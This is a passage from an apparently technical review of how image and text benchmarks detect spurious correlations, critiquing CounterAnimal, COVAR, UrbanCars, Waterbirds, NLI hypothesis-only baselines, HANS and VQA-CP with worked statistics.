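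A second label set gives each animal only 20 candidate names, those the selecting model scores as most similar to the animal's photographs. Wang and colleagues made it for models that need too much compute to run on 1,000 names. The shorter list hardly changed the selecting model's drop (31.0 points), so the names it confuses with the right one are mostly among the 20.

With 20 names, two vision-language models of the time had smaller drops than most CLIP models: 8.3 points for MiniGPT4 and 10.0 for LLaVA 1.5. But they recognized fewer than half of the easy photographs, so they had less accuracy to lose. MiniGPT4 lost 17% of its easy-group accuracy and LLaVA 25%, against 17% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. (The paper's main comparison prints the 1,000-name scores for CLIP beside the 20-name scores for the other two. The correct CLIP figures are in its appendix.)

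The dataset's project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls the two groups "common" and "counter" and claims that the drop in performance between them measures how much a model relies on backgrounds. That would be true only if the photographs in the two groups were equally hard to classify apart from their backgrounds.

### What else the selection rule picks up

The rule keeps any pair of backgrounds with different accuracies, whatever caused the difference. Suppose a model ignores backgrounds and recognizes 90% of nearby pelicans and 50% of distant ones. If 80% of the pelicans on water are nearby, but only 20% of those in the sky are, the model scores 82% on water and 58% in the sky. The rule would keep this pair and count the 24-point gap as evidence of a spurious correlation.

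This explanation could apply to several of CounterAnimal's pairs. The hard background is sky for pelicans, flamingos and black storks, a person for dung beetles and cicadas, and a tree for lions, cheetahs and jaguars, where branches can cover part of the animal. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans go from snow to grass, and both are white in winter and mostly brown in summer. One of the two bird pairs that Zaazou and Thomas took from CounterAnimal includes ptarmigans. A classifier that learns "ptarmigan" from white birds on snow may fail on brown birds on grass because of their plumage.

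Wang and colleagues checked the pretraining data with a search tool for LAION images. For 36 of the 44 animals in their table, the search returned more photographs with the easy background than with the hard one, such as 17 polar bears on snow and 1 on grass. The counts are small, but they suggest that CLIP had a correlation to learn for most animals. Arctic foxes are an exception, with 23 photographs on snow and 26 on grass, but the selecting model's accuracy on them still fell from 67.5% on snow to 26.1% on grass. A shortage of photographs on grass can't explain that drop, but the foxes' summer coat might.

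Water snakes provide better evidence that the background affects recognition. The selecting model recognized 68.9% of them in water and 1.2% on the ground, and accuracy also fell by 37 to 69 percentage points for the four other CLIP models with published results for each animal. The class name contains the word "water", so a model that matches images to text is likely to favor that name when the image shows water.

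Chance inflates the selected gaps. A group has about 130 to 160 photographs on average. If a model's true accuracy is 70% on each of two backgrounds with 130 photographs each, its measured accuracies will differ by more than 5 points 38% of the time. With four equally hard backgrounds, the expected gap between the best and the worst is about 8 points. This is well below the average drop of 30 points, but it is enough to let into the dataset animals for which the background makes no difference.

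Wang and colleagues defend their method by noting that the drop also appears in CLIP models that played no part in the selection. Among models trained on the same data as the selecting model, it was 20.9 points for a ViT-B/16 and 17.6 for a ViT-L/14. Among models with the same architecture but other training data, it was 23.5 points (OpenAI's data) and 24.2 (LAION-2B). The gap is therefore not specific to one model. But a distant bird or a half-hidden lion is hard for all of these models to classify, so they would do worse on the same photographs even if none of them used the background. Testing more models on the same photographs also can't remove chance differences in the photographs.

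The selecting model's drop is 6 to 8 points larger than the drops of the three other CLIP models with the same architecture and image size, which roughly estimates how far the selection fitted that model in particular. The researchers acknowledge some overfitting. For hyenas and beavers, some other CLIP models did better on the hard group than on the easy one. When the researchers replaced their single prompt, "A photo of" followed by the name, with an average over 80 prompts, the selecting model's drop shrank to 23.5 points. They conclude that the selection overfitted the prompt more than the model. But the drops of the three similar models also shrank, by 3 to 5 points, and the selecting model still had the largest drop, so the selection probably overfitted both the prompt and the model.

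A designer can remove the chance differences by selecting animals with half of the photographs and scoring models on the other half. Differences in pose, distance or coat would remain, because they vary with the background in both halves. To remove them, the designer has to match the photographs on these properties or put the same animal on both backgrounds.

### How selection biases a comparison between models

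Wang and colleagues also report that ImageNet-trained models are more robust than CLIP on CounterAnimal. Selecting test data by one model's errors biases this kind of comparison. Suppose models A and B each lose 20 points on a random half of the animals and nothing on the rest, so each has an average drop of 10 points. The two halves are independent. If a designer keeps only the animals on which A loses accuracy, A's average drop rises to 20 points and B's stays at 10. Selecting with B would reverse the ranking. Other CLIP models share much of their training method, and sometimes their data, with the selecting model, so they probably have part of the same disadvantage.

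The researchers say they biased the dataset's construction towards CLIP because they wanted to find CLIP's spurious correlations. The dataset is therefore useful for comparing CLIP models with each other, but a poor basis for ranking CLIP against other models.

The drop tends to shrink as accuracy on the easy photographs rises, which further complicates the ranking. The table pairs CLIP models with ImageNet models that have nearly the same easy-group accuracy. All scores are from 2024 and use the 1,000 names.

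| CLIP model (training data) | Easy | Drop | ImageNet model | Easy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 16.5 | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 17.3 |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 82.2% | 16.0 | ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 13.6 |
| ViT-B/16 (DFN-2B) | 85.0% | 14.4 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 (DataComp-1B) | 89.3% | 9.4 | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 7.7 |

The ImageNet model had the smaller drop in three of the four pairs, by 2 to 4 points. A large CLIP model trained on filtered data (ViT-H/14 at higher resolution) had a drop of 6.6 points, smaller than any ImageNet model's in the study. Selection alone might produce a remaining difference of a few points, because the selecting model exceeded its closest relatives by 6 to 8 points.

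The paper better supports a more modest claim, that CLIP's training objective doesn't protect against a spurious correlation. The researchers made ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine object classes on coloured backgrounds, with 80% of each class's images on a colour assigned to that class. They fine-tuned CLIP models on it with either CLIP's own objective or ordinary supervised training, then tested them on other colour combinations. CLIP's objective gave no meaningful advantage over supervised training, even when the captions named the background colour. Because the researchers assigned the background colours themselves, pose and distance can't explain the result.

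### Removing the backgrounds

If the background causes the gap between the easy and hard groups, removing it from both should close the gap. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a ViT-L/14 CLIP model in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*. Their method uses a segmentation model, HQES, to divide each photograph into regions. It isolates each region on a grey background, crops the image around it and enlarges the result. It then picks one region as the main object, and CLIP classifies only that region.

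They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as a fourth image channel and focuses on the marked region while the rest of the image stays visible.

| Model and region selector | Gap between easy and hard |
|---|---|
| CLIP, whole photograph | 15.0 points |
| CLIP, region chosen with the true label | 8.5 |
| CLIP, region chosen without the label | 8.8 |
| AlphaCLIP, whole photograph | 17.0 |
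| AlphaCLIP, region chosen with the true label | 15.2 |
| AlphaCLIP, region chosen without the label | 16.4 |

Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be about 8 to 10 points harder regardless of background, and that backgrounds contribute to the gap but might not be its main cause.

The selector with the smallest gaps, called "Class-Aided", picks the region for which the model gives the true label the highest probability. The researchers offer it as a diagnostic, not a usable method, since nobody knows the true label in practice. It can distort the gap in two ways. First, it searches for a region that yields the right answer, and the hard group has more wrong answers to correct, so the search may close part of the gap even without removing the background. Second, it can pick a region of background. If the model gives "polar bear" a higher probability for a patch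 of snow than for the bear, the selector keeps the snow, and the easy group keeps its advantage.

With few classes, the first of these effects can be very large. In a two-class task, a model that guessed at random on each of five regions would be right on at least one of them 97% of the time. On Waterbirds, the selector that saw the label raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0%, while the label-free selector raised it only to 86.8%. A chance match is much less likely among CounterAnimal's 1,000 names. There, the label-free selector, which picks the region where an ensemble of five models is most certain, left a gap of 8.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the selector that saw the label. Access to the label therefore explains neither the narrowing of the gap on CounterAnimal nor the 8.5 points that remained.

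Other parts of the procedure make the estimate less certain. Cropping and enlarging make a distant animal as large as a nearby one, so some of the 6.5-point reduction may come from equalizing size. On the other hand, imperfect masks may leave scenery in place or cut off parts of the animal. With cruder masks from another method, FT-Dinosaur, the gap was 12.7 points, so better masks than HQES's might reduce it below 8.5 points.

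The AlphaCLIP result is weaker evidence than the comparison with grey backgrounds, because the background stays in the image. Rubinstein and colleagues note that backgrounds still affect AlphaCLIP somewhat, so its remaining 15.2-point gap may include a good deal of background reliance. The grey-background comparison suggests that more than half of the original gap remains without the backgrounds, though the exact share depends on the masks and the cropping.

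### Attributing errors one at a time

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) looked at individual predictions instead. Their method groups the patches of an image into clusters with similar representations. It then blocks the model's attention to one cluster at a time and measures how much the image's match with a class name weakens. The clusters whose blocking weakens the match most form a heat map of the regions that mattered to the prediction.

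For each wrong answer, they made a heat map for the predicted class name and compared it with foreground and background masks from GroundedSAM, a segmentation program. If the map overlapped mainly with the background, they counted the error as background-driven. For foreground-driven errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the predicted and true classes look alike, as a siamang and a chimpanzee do. If so, they counted the error as a fine-grained confusion.

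They ran this on a ViT-B/16 CLIP model, which misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. They attributed 6.23% of cases in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set to the background, and 60.4% across both sets to fine-grained confusion. The paper doesn't state the denominator, but these must be percentages of the errors, not of all photographs, because 60.4% is higher than the error rate in either set.

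Background-driven errors occur on 2.0% of all photographs in the easy set (6.23% of the 32.1% misclassified) and 3.4% in the hard set (7.26% of the 46.6% misclassified). The rate is more than 50% higher in the hard set, although the paper describes the two shares of errors as nearly identical. The difference of 1.4 points is about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in accuracy, so by this count the background explains very little of the gap.

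Removing the backgrounds had reduced the gap by 43%, much more than a tenth. The figures may differ because the heat map shows where most of the match came from, while a small contribution from the background can change the answer when two classes have similar scores. Suppose a photo shows a prairie chicken on snow. The bird adds 5 points to "prairie chicken" and 4 to "ptarmigan", and the snow adds 2 to "ptarmigan", so the model answers "ptarmigan", by 6 to 5. Two thirds of the winning score comes from the bird, so the heat map centres on the bird, and GPT-4o would probably call the two species similar. The method would therefore record a fine-grained confusion, even though the model would have identified the bird correctly on grass.

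A model can therefore both rely on backgrounds and confuse similar species, and a misleading background has the most influence when species look alike. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between easy and hard photographs for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was 15.1 points in top-1 accuracy but 2.9 points in top-5 accuracy. In most of the extra errors on hard photographs, the right name was still among the model's top five answers, which could be due to a misleading background or a less clear view of the animal.

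The masks may also cause an undercount. Agarwal and colleagues asked GroundedSAM for the animal and any "foreground objects", so that distracting objects such as a bucket would count as foreground. A hand holding a beetle probably counts as foreground too, although CounterAnimal treats it as background. For these reasons, the 6.23% and 7.26% are better read as lower limits on how often the background changed an answer. A researcher could get closer to the true figure by mapping the difference between the scores of the predicted and true names, since that difference decides the prediction.

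### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built a replacement, COVAR ("controlled variants"), that changes one property of an image at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, which include vehicles and household objects as well as animals, and used an image-editing model to put each object on 20 backgrounds, from desert to living room. They then made 11 more versions of each of these 33,000 images: four with the object smaller, two from new viewpoints, and one each flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, shifted, cropped and rotated. The full set has 396,000 images.

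Putting the same polar bear on snow and on grass avoids the main flaw of CounterAnimal, because the bear's pose and coat stay the same as long as the editing model doesn't change them. The ViT-B/16's accuracy was 23.8 points lower on average on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. It fell by more than 50 points for some classes, including slugs and water ouzels, but hardly at all for chimpanzees. The average drop includes any harm from the editing itself, because the original photographs are unedited. Comparing two edited images of the same object, such as a zebra on a savanna and on snow, would cancel most of that harm, and COVAR contains the images needed for this comparison.

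The denominator also matters for COVAR's results. The paper reports background-driven errors as a share of all errors, and the last column below converts them to a share of all images. The model is OpenAI's ViT-B/16.

| Version | Accuracy | Background-driven, of errors | Background-driven, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| Also upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |
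| Also from a new viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| Also smaller | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

Changing the viewpoint raised background-driven errors from 7.5% to 12.4% of all images. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the change lowers accuracy without much increase in background reliance, because the share of errors driven by the background barely moved, but the total number of errors rose by half. When the object was smaller, background-driven errors more than tripled. This increase doesn't show that the model gives backgrounds more weight, because a small object offers less detail and leaves more background for the heat map to cover.

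COVAR's most direct evidence is the model's wrong answers. Across all objects placed on a railway track, the model's most frequent predictions included "locomotive" and "bullet train". It called an African elephant on a track a freight car, and a barn spider on a beach a crab. Poor editing could lower accuracy, but it would not by itself bias the errors towards trains on tracks and crabs on beaches.

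### Two planted cues at once

Even when designers plant the confound themselves, a second cue can affect the result. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied this with UrbanCars, a dataset in which both cues are deliberate. The task is to tell urban cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) from country cars (such as trucks and vans). They pasted each car onto an urban or country background and added an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, or a country one, such as a cow.

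In the training set, the background and the object each match the class in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of each combination. The table shows how much accuracy falls when one or both cues don't match the class, compared with average accuracy weighted by each group's share of the training set. A negative number means accuracy rose. All the models are ResNet-50s.

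| Method | Cues labelled for training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |

Subsampling discards images until the labelled groups are equal in size. With background labels, it removed the accuracy drop from a misleading background but more than tripled the drop from a misleading object. On a benchmark that recorded only backgrounds, it would have appeared to solve the problem completely. Group DRO shows the same pattern when given labels for either cue alone. With labels for both cues, Group DRO reduced all three drops, but average accuracy fell by 6 points.

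Li and colleagues describe this as amplifying the second shortcut, but a model can become more vulnerable to a misleading object without giving objects more weight. Under standard training, when the background is right and the object is wrong, the two cues tend to cancel, and the model relies on the car. If the model stops using the background, the background no longer offsets the misleading object. The row for subsampling with background labels fits this account. A misleading object lowers accuracy by about 36 points whether or not the background also misleads, as expected if the model ignores backgrounds. That drop lies between the two for standard training, which are 11 points when only the object misleads and 69 when both cues do. With object labels, a misleading background alone lowers accuracy by 60 points, close to the 69 for both cues under standard training. A heavier weight on the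 background is a more likely explanation there, although subsampling also leaves fewer images from which to learn the cars.

Methods that have no labels for the cues depend on when a network learns each one. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When its first model trained for one pass, Just Train Twice reduced the background drop to 8.1 points but raised the object drop to 13.3. With two passes, the background drop was 23.3 points and the object drop was 5.3. A designer who knew only about the background could therefore choose one pass, while a designer who knew only about the object could choose two.

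Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, had drops of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points and an average accuracy of 96.7%. It trains separate final layers on images with swapped backgrounds and images with swapped objects, so it requires knowing about both cues beforehand. A benchmark designer who suspects a second cue can label it in the test set, even if the training set lacks those labels, and report accuracy for each combination of cues, as UrbanCars does.

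### A watermark in one ImageNet class

The same researchers found a signal that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training images of cartons (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. A ResNet-50 recognized only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of validation images overall. Its saliency maps showed that it focused on the watermark in training images.

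ImageNet-W adds a transparent watermark with the Chinese word for "shortcut" to every ImageNet validation image to measure the effect of watermarks on classification. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average fall across the models tested was 10.7 points. But the ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, which is hard to explain unless the network had learned to associate watermarks with cartons.

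The overall fall in accuracy is less specific to the carton shortcut, because a watermark in the middle of an image also covers part of the object. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of its 26.7-point loss in accuracy probably came from confusion with other classes. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, but the average probability for "carton" rose by just 0.01 points. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points, or 6 of the 50 carton images in the validation set. On those 50 images, CLIP models trained on LAION, whose carton pictures also have watermarks, gained 12 to 16 points in accuracy and had larger increases in the probability of "carton".

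Such small numbers also weaken some of the ImageNet evidence that reducing one shortcut increases another. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50's last layer on images with altered textures, the accuracy gain on carton images from adding a watermark rose from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three images. The claim is supported mainly by the UrbanCars results, where the differences are much larger.

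### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Waterbirds also has an unintended difference in its labels. One published species table lists the Western Meadowlark, a songbird of open grassland, as a waterbird. This is probably because a text search for "tern", meant to find the seabirds, also matched "Western" and "Eastern". The same search would mislabel two other land birds in CUB, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Wood Pewee.

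The 5,794 test images cover 200 species, with about 29 images per species, so three mislabelled species would account for about 87 of the 1,284 test waterbirds, or 7%. A zero-shot model that recognized every bird and was unaffected by the background would then have a worst-group accuracy of only about 93%. A trained model can learn the wrong labels because the training set has the same ones, but that set would include only a handful of these birds on land.

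The wrong labels affect models differently. A model that classifies by the bird gets a meadowlark "wrong" on any background, while one that classifies by the background gets it "right" on water and "wrong" on land, which widens that model's gap between the two waterbird groups. The effect is small compared with the 35-point gap of the original ResNet50, but it matters more when methods score close to the limit. In a comparison by Rubinstein and colleagues, five trained methods have worst-group accuracies between 89.8% and 91.8%, and the differences among them may depend on how each method classifies a few dozen mislabelled songbirds.

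## Finding unintended signals in text and question-answering datasets

Many text datasets consist of sentences that paid workers wrote to fit a given label. The workers' writing habits can reveal the label, much as the watermark revealed the carton label in ImageNet. The best-studied case is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Each NLI example has a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. Since the label describes how the two sentences relate, a model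 that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always predicts the most common label.

### Predicting the label without the premise

Two papers tested this with baselines given only the hypothesis. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI, where the most common label covers 34.3%, and on 53.9% of MultiNLI's in-domain test set, where the most common label covers 35.4%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

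| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates about a noun's properties | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Automatic word replacement | 61.1% | 57.5% |

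By the Fano bound applied earlier to ImageNet-9, 69.0% accuracy on SNLI means the hypothesis carries at least 0.38 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the label. Researchers still run the test, as *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) does with ELECTRA, a pretrained language model.

A hypothesis-only model can score well by using knowledge about the world or by detecting flaws in the writing. SPR contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. The model beat the best published result on SPR (80.6%), apparently by learning which nouns name people. In FN+, a program created hypotheses by replacing one word of the premise, and bad replacements often made them ungrammatical. When Poliak and colleagues read a sample, 88% of the hypotheses that the model had correctly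 labelled "entailed" were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled "not entailed".

### The writing habits behind the scores

Workers who had to write a true sentence quickly tended to make the premise vaguer, replacing "guitar" with "instrument" or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added a detail that the caption left open, such as an adjective or a purpose. For a contradiction, they negated something or described the people in the picture as sleeping. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 uses of "Nobody" and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" in SNLI hypotheses were in contradictions. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

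Hypothesis length is also correlated with the label in SNLI. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Some workers seem to have produced entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

The instructions may have taught the workers some of these habits. The SNLI guidelines paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were later found among the words most strongly associated with entailment. The neutral example added "to catch a stick", the kind of purpose clause that became typical of neutral hypotheses. Instructions can shape the wording in this way wherever people write examples to fit a label, including the prompts used to train safety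 classifiers.

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full NLI models depended on these habits by splitting the test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had not. DIIN, the strongest of their three models, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples, 72.7% on the hard ones and 86.5% overall. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. The drop probably overstates DIIN's reliance on these habits, because selecting the examples that one classifier gets wrong also collects wrong labels and unusual sentences, as the selection for CounterAnimal did with photographs. A model that made the same guesses as fastText would score zero on the hard examples, so DIIN must have used the premises substantially.

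Deleting the easy examples from the training data doesn't solve the problem either. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a sign that the label is not "contradiction".

### Whether every telltale word is spurious

"Nobody" is clearly a giveaway, but a word can also correlate with a label because of its meaning. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. In their example, "amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. In their ideal dataset, each label is equally likely given any single word.

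They model the bias of human authors as rejection. Suppose an author who thinks of a negative example containing some word discards it with probability r and thinks of another. If the word was balanced between two labels to begin with, the share of its examples that are positive becomes

p(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r at 0.5, this is 67%. Collecting more data from the same authors doesn't bring it back to 50%. It only makes the imbalance easier to detect. Their test compares the observed share p̂ with the expected share p₀ over the word's n occurrences:

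z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is one third. A word that appears with one label 40% of the time has a z of 1.4 after 100 occurrences and 14 after 10,000. The threshold is about 5, because the test covers about 28,000 words. The test therefore flags very common words with slight imbalances, such as "for" and "to", which appear disproportionately with the neutral label.

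Words that correlate with a label seem to affect models. When Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI model a single word as its whole input, the 50 words most strongly correlated with each label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the 50 least correlated words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat these words differently in a sentence.

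In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replied to Gardner and colleagues with the example "the pizza was amazing". Suppose the reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Gardner and colleagues treat both correlations the same way, but Eisenstein distinguishes them by the effect of changing each word. The review stays positive if "pizza" becomes "movie", but usually not if "amazing" becomes "greasy". Because the label is invariant to "pizza" but not to "amazing", only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense.

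The difference matters when the data change. A model that judges reviews by the word "pizza" would fail on reviews by diners who dislike pizza, but "amazing" would probably still be praise.

Eisenstein also shows that a label can depend on a word that is uninformative on its own. A dataset might contain four equally frequent reviews, "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" (both positive), and "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" (both negative). "Delicious" appears equally often with each label, yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the label. This balance requires exactly half of the sentences to be negated, which doesn't happen in ordinary text. Nearly every word will therefore correlate with the label a little, and Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can identify the correlations that threaten robustness.

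The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for someone who just wants accurate sentiment labels, and they object to it only as evidence that a machine understands language. Eisenstein's criterion is more practical for building a spurious-correlation benchmark because it picks out features, like the background in Waterbirds, that a designer can vary without changing the right answer. The statistical test is still a quick way to list candidate features.

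Negation fits neither account well. Removing "not" from a hypothesis often changes the label, but "not means contradiction" is still a bad rule. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, on which the label does depend, are the more common kind in language tasks, and that neither principle holds for them. To test reliance on negation, a benchmark needs negated hypotheses under all three labels.

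Editing existing examples is one way to get them, and here the analysis by Gardner and colleagues yields a usable rule: about half of the edits should change the label. Suppose 80% of the reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, and editors change other words. If every edit flips the label, only 20% of the edited reviews with "amazing" are positive, and the bias has merely reversed. If half of them do, the share is 50%. In edited questions from BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading task, the typical word had a flip rate of 43%, and almost all the imbalances disappeared. In edited film reviews from IMDb every edit flipped the label, and the edited set was about as imbalanced as the original. (In the example, pooling the edited reviews with the originals would balance the word as well.)

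### Three labels in training and two in the test

A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect a shortcut that depends on both sentences, such as the number of words they share. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to test for this kind of shortcut. In MultiNLI's training data, they found 2,419 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The label is "entailment" for 2,158 of them and something else for the other 261. A model could learn to predict entailment from shared words. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise only, so the model could handle those with a separate rule about negation.

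HANS has 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, generated from 30 templates, and every hypothesis reuses its premise's words. In half of the pairs, the premise entails the hypothesis. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer". In the other half it doesn't, as with "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". McCoy and colleagues labelled the pairs without entailment "non-entailment" because it was often unclear whether they were neutral or contradictory. The models still chose among the three labels they had learned from MultiNLI, and the researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

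This merge changes what the scores mean. The table compares four simple strategies with BERT, the strongest language model in the study. BERT's scores are averages over the three types of overlap in HANS.

| Strategy or model | Entailment pairs | Non-entailment pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess between two labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Guess among three labels, then merge | 33% | 67% | 50% |
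| Always "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Never "entailment" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| BERT (2019) | 97% | 12% | 55% |

The paper puts chance accuracy at 50%, which is correct for the whole test. But a model that picks at random among its three labels gets 67% of the non-entailment pairs right, because two of the three labels count as correct. A model that never answers "entailment" gets all of those pairs right without reading either sentence.

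Reporting accuracy only on the non-entailment pairs, where the shortcut fails, can be misleading. Suppose a new training method makes BERT answer "entailment" less often, so that its accuracy falls from 97% to 60% on the entailment pairs and rises from 12% to 49% on the non-entailment pairs. The non-entailment pairs alone would suggest a 37-point gain in robustness, even though overall accuracy is unchanged.

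The way the labels are merged can matter too. If a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.40, "neutral" 0.35 and "contradiction" 0.25, "entailment" is the highest single label, but "neutral" and "contradiction" add up to 0.60. McCoy and colleagues tried both taking the highest label and adding the two probabilities, and found little difference because their models nearly always gave one label more than half of the probability. They also tried merging the labels before training. BERT still got only about 9% of the non-entailment pairs right, so the merge didn't cause the failure.

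Every HANS pair has overlapping words, so HANS alone can't distinguish a model that uses overlap from one that answers "entailment" to everything. BERT scores 84% on MultiNLI, so it isn't answering "entailment" to everything. Hard sentences don't explain BERT's errors on HANS either, since online workers averaged 76%, with almost the same accuracy on entailment and non-entailment pairs, and three linguists averaged 97%.

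When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. This shows that BERT can learn the templates, but it may not have learned the grammar behind them. In further experiments, they left some templates out of the training data. When either the entailed or the non-entailed passives were missing, BERT got every example of the missing kind wrong. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, linking passive sentences to whichever label they had in training.

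### A test set that reverses the training answers

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about an image, but it can guess some answers from the question alone. For example, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". VQA-CP (for "changing priors") tests whether models rely on such patterns. Its designers sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their opening words, then assigned each combination of type and answer to either training or test. As a result, answers that are common for a question type in training are rare in the test, and vice versa.

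This test set, like any on which the confound is usually wrong, lowers the score of a model that repeats the training frequencies but raises the score of one that reverses them. If "yes" is the right answer to 90% of one type of question in training but only 10% in the test, a program that randomly answers "no" 90% of the time scores 82% on those questions without looking at any image.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) tried this on the real dataset in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. Their random program samples each answer in proportion to how often it appears in training for that question type, and the inverted version samples in inverse proportion to that frequency. The first column below comes from 8,000 questions they held out from the training set, and the other three come from the VQA-CP test set.

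| Method | Yes/no, held-out | Yes/no, test | Number, test | Other, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.1% | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Random, inverted | 55.4% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard model | 79.5% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% |
| Standard model without its top answer | 44.1% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% |
| Standard model with random-image training | 64.2% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% |

The best published methods in the comparison reached 72.8% on yes/no questions and 31.1% on questions about numbers. A program that did not use the image scored higher on both. A standard model that discarded its highest-scoring answer also beat the published methods on yes/no questions.

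The method in the last row is the closest to those researchers had seriously proposed. During training, it pairs each question with a random image and lowers the score of the answer that was right for the original image. Its stated aim is to stop the model from answering without visual evidence, but the penalty also pushes the model away from common answers for each question type, which raises its score on this test. Its overall test accuracy was 55.4%, above the published best of 52.0%, but its overall accuracy on the held-out questions was ten points below the standard model's.

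Teney and colleagues found three practices that let such gains be mistaken for better use of the image. Many methods relied on knowing how the designers had built the split. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings by test accuracy, which favoured settings that reversed the answers even if nobody intended it. They also checked performance on ordinary data only after retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and there is little to reverse. After such retraining, the two random programs scored 65.6% and 64.1% on yes/no questions, whereas without it they were almost 15 points apart on the held-out VQA-CP questions.

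The researchers recommend testing the same trained model on both held-out training questions and the test set, and focusing on the "other" questions, where guessing is useless because there are many possible answers. For future datasets, they recommend several splits with different degrees of shift. A designer could also score "yes" and "no" separately within each question type and use worst-group accuracy, which a model can't raise by always reversing the training answer.

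### Collecting cues from a model's mistakes

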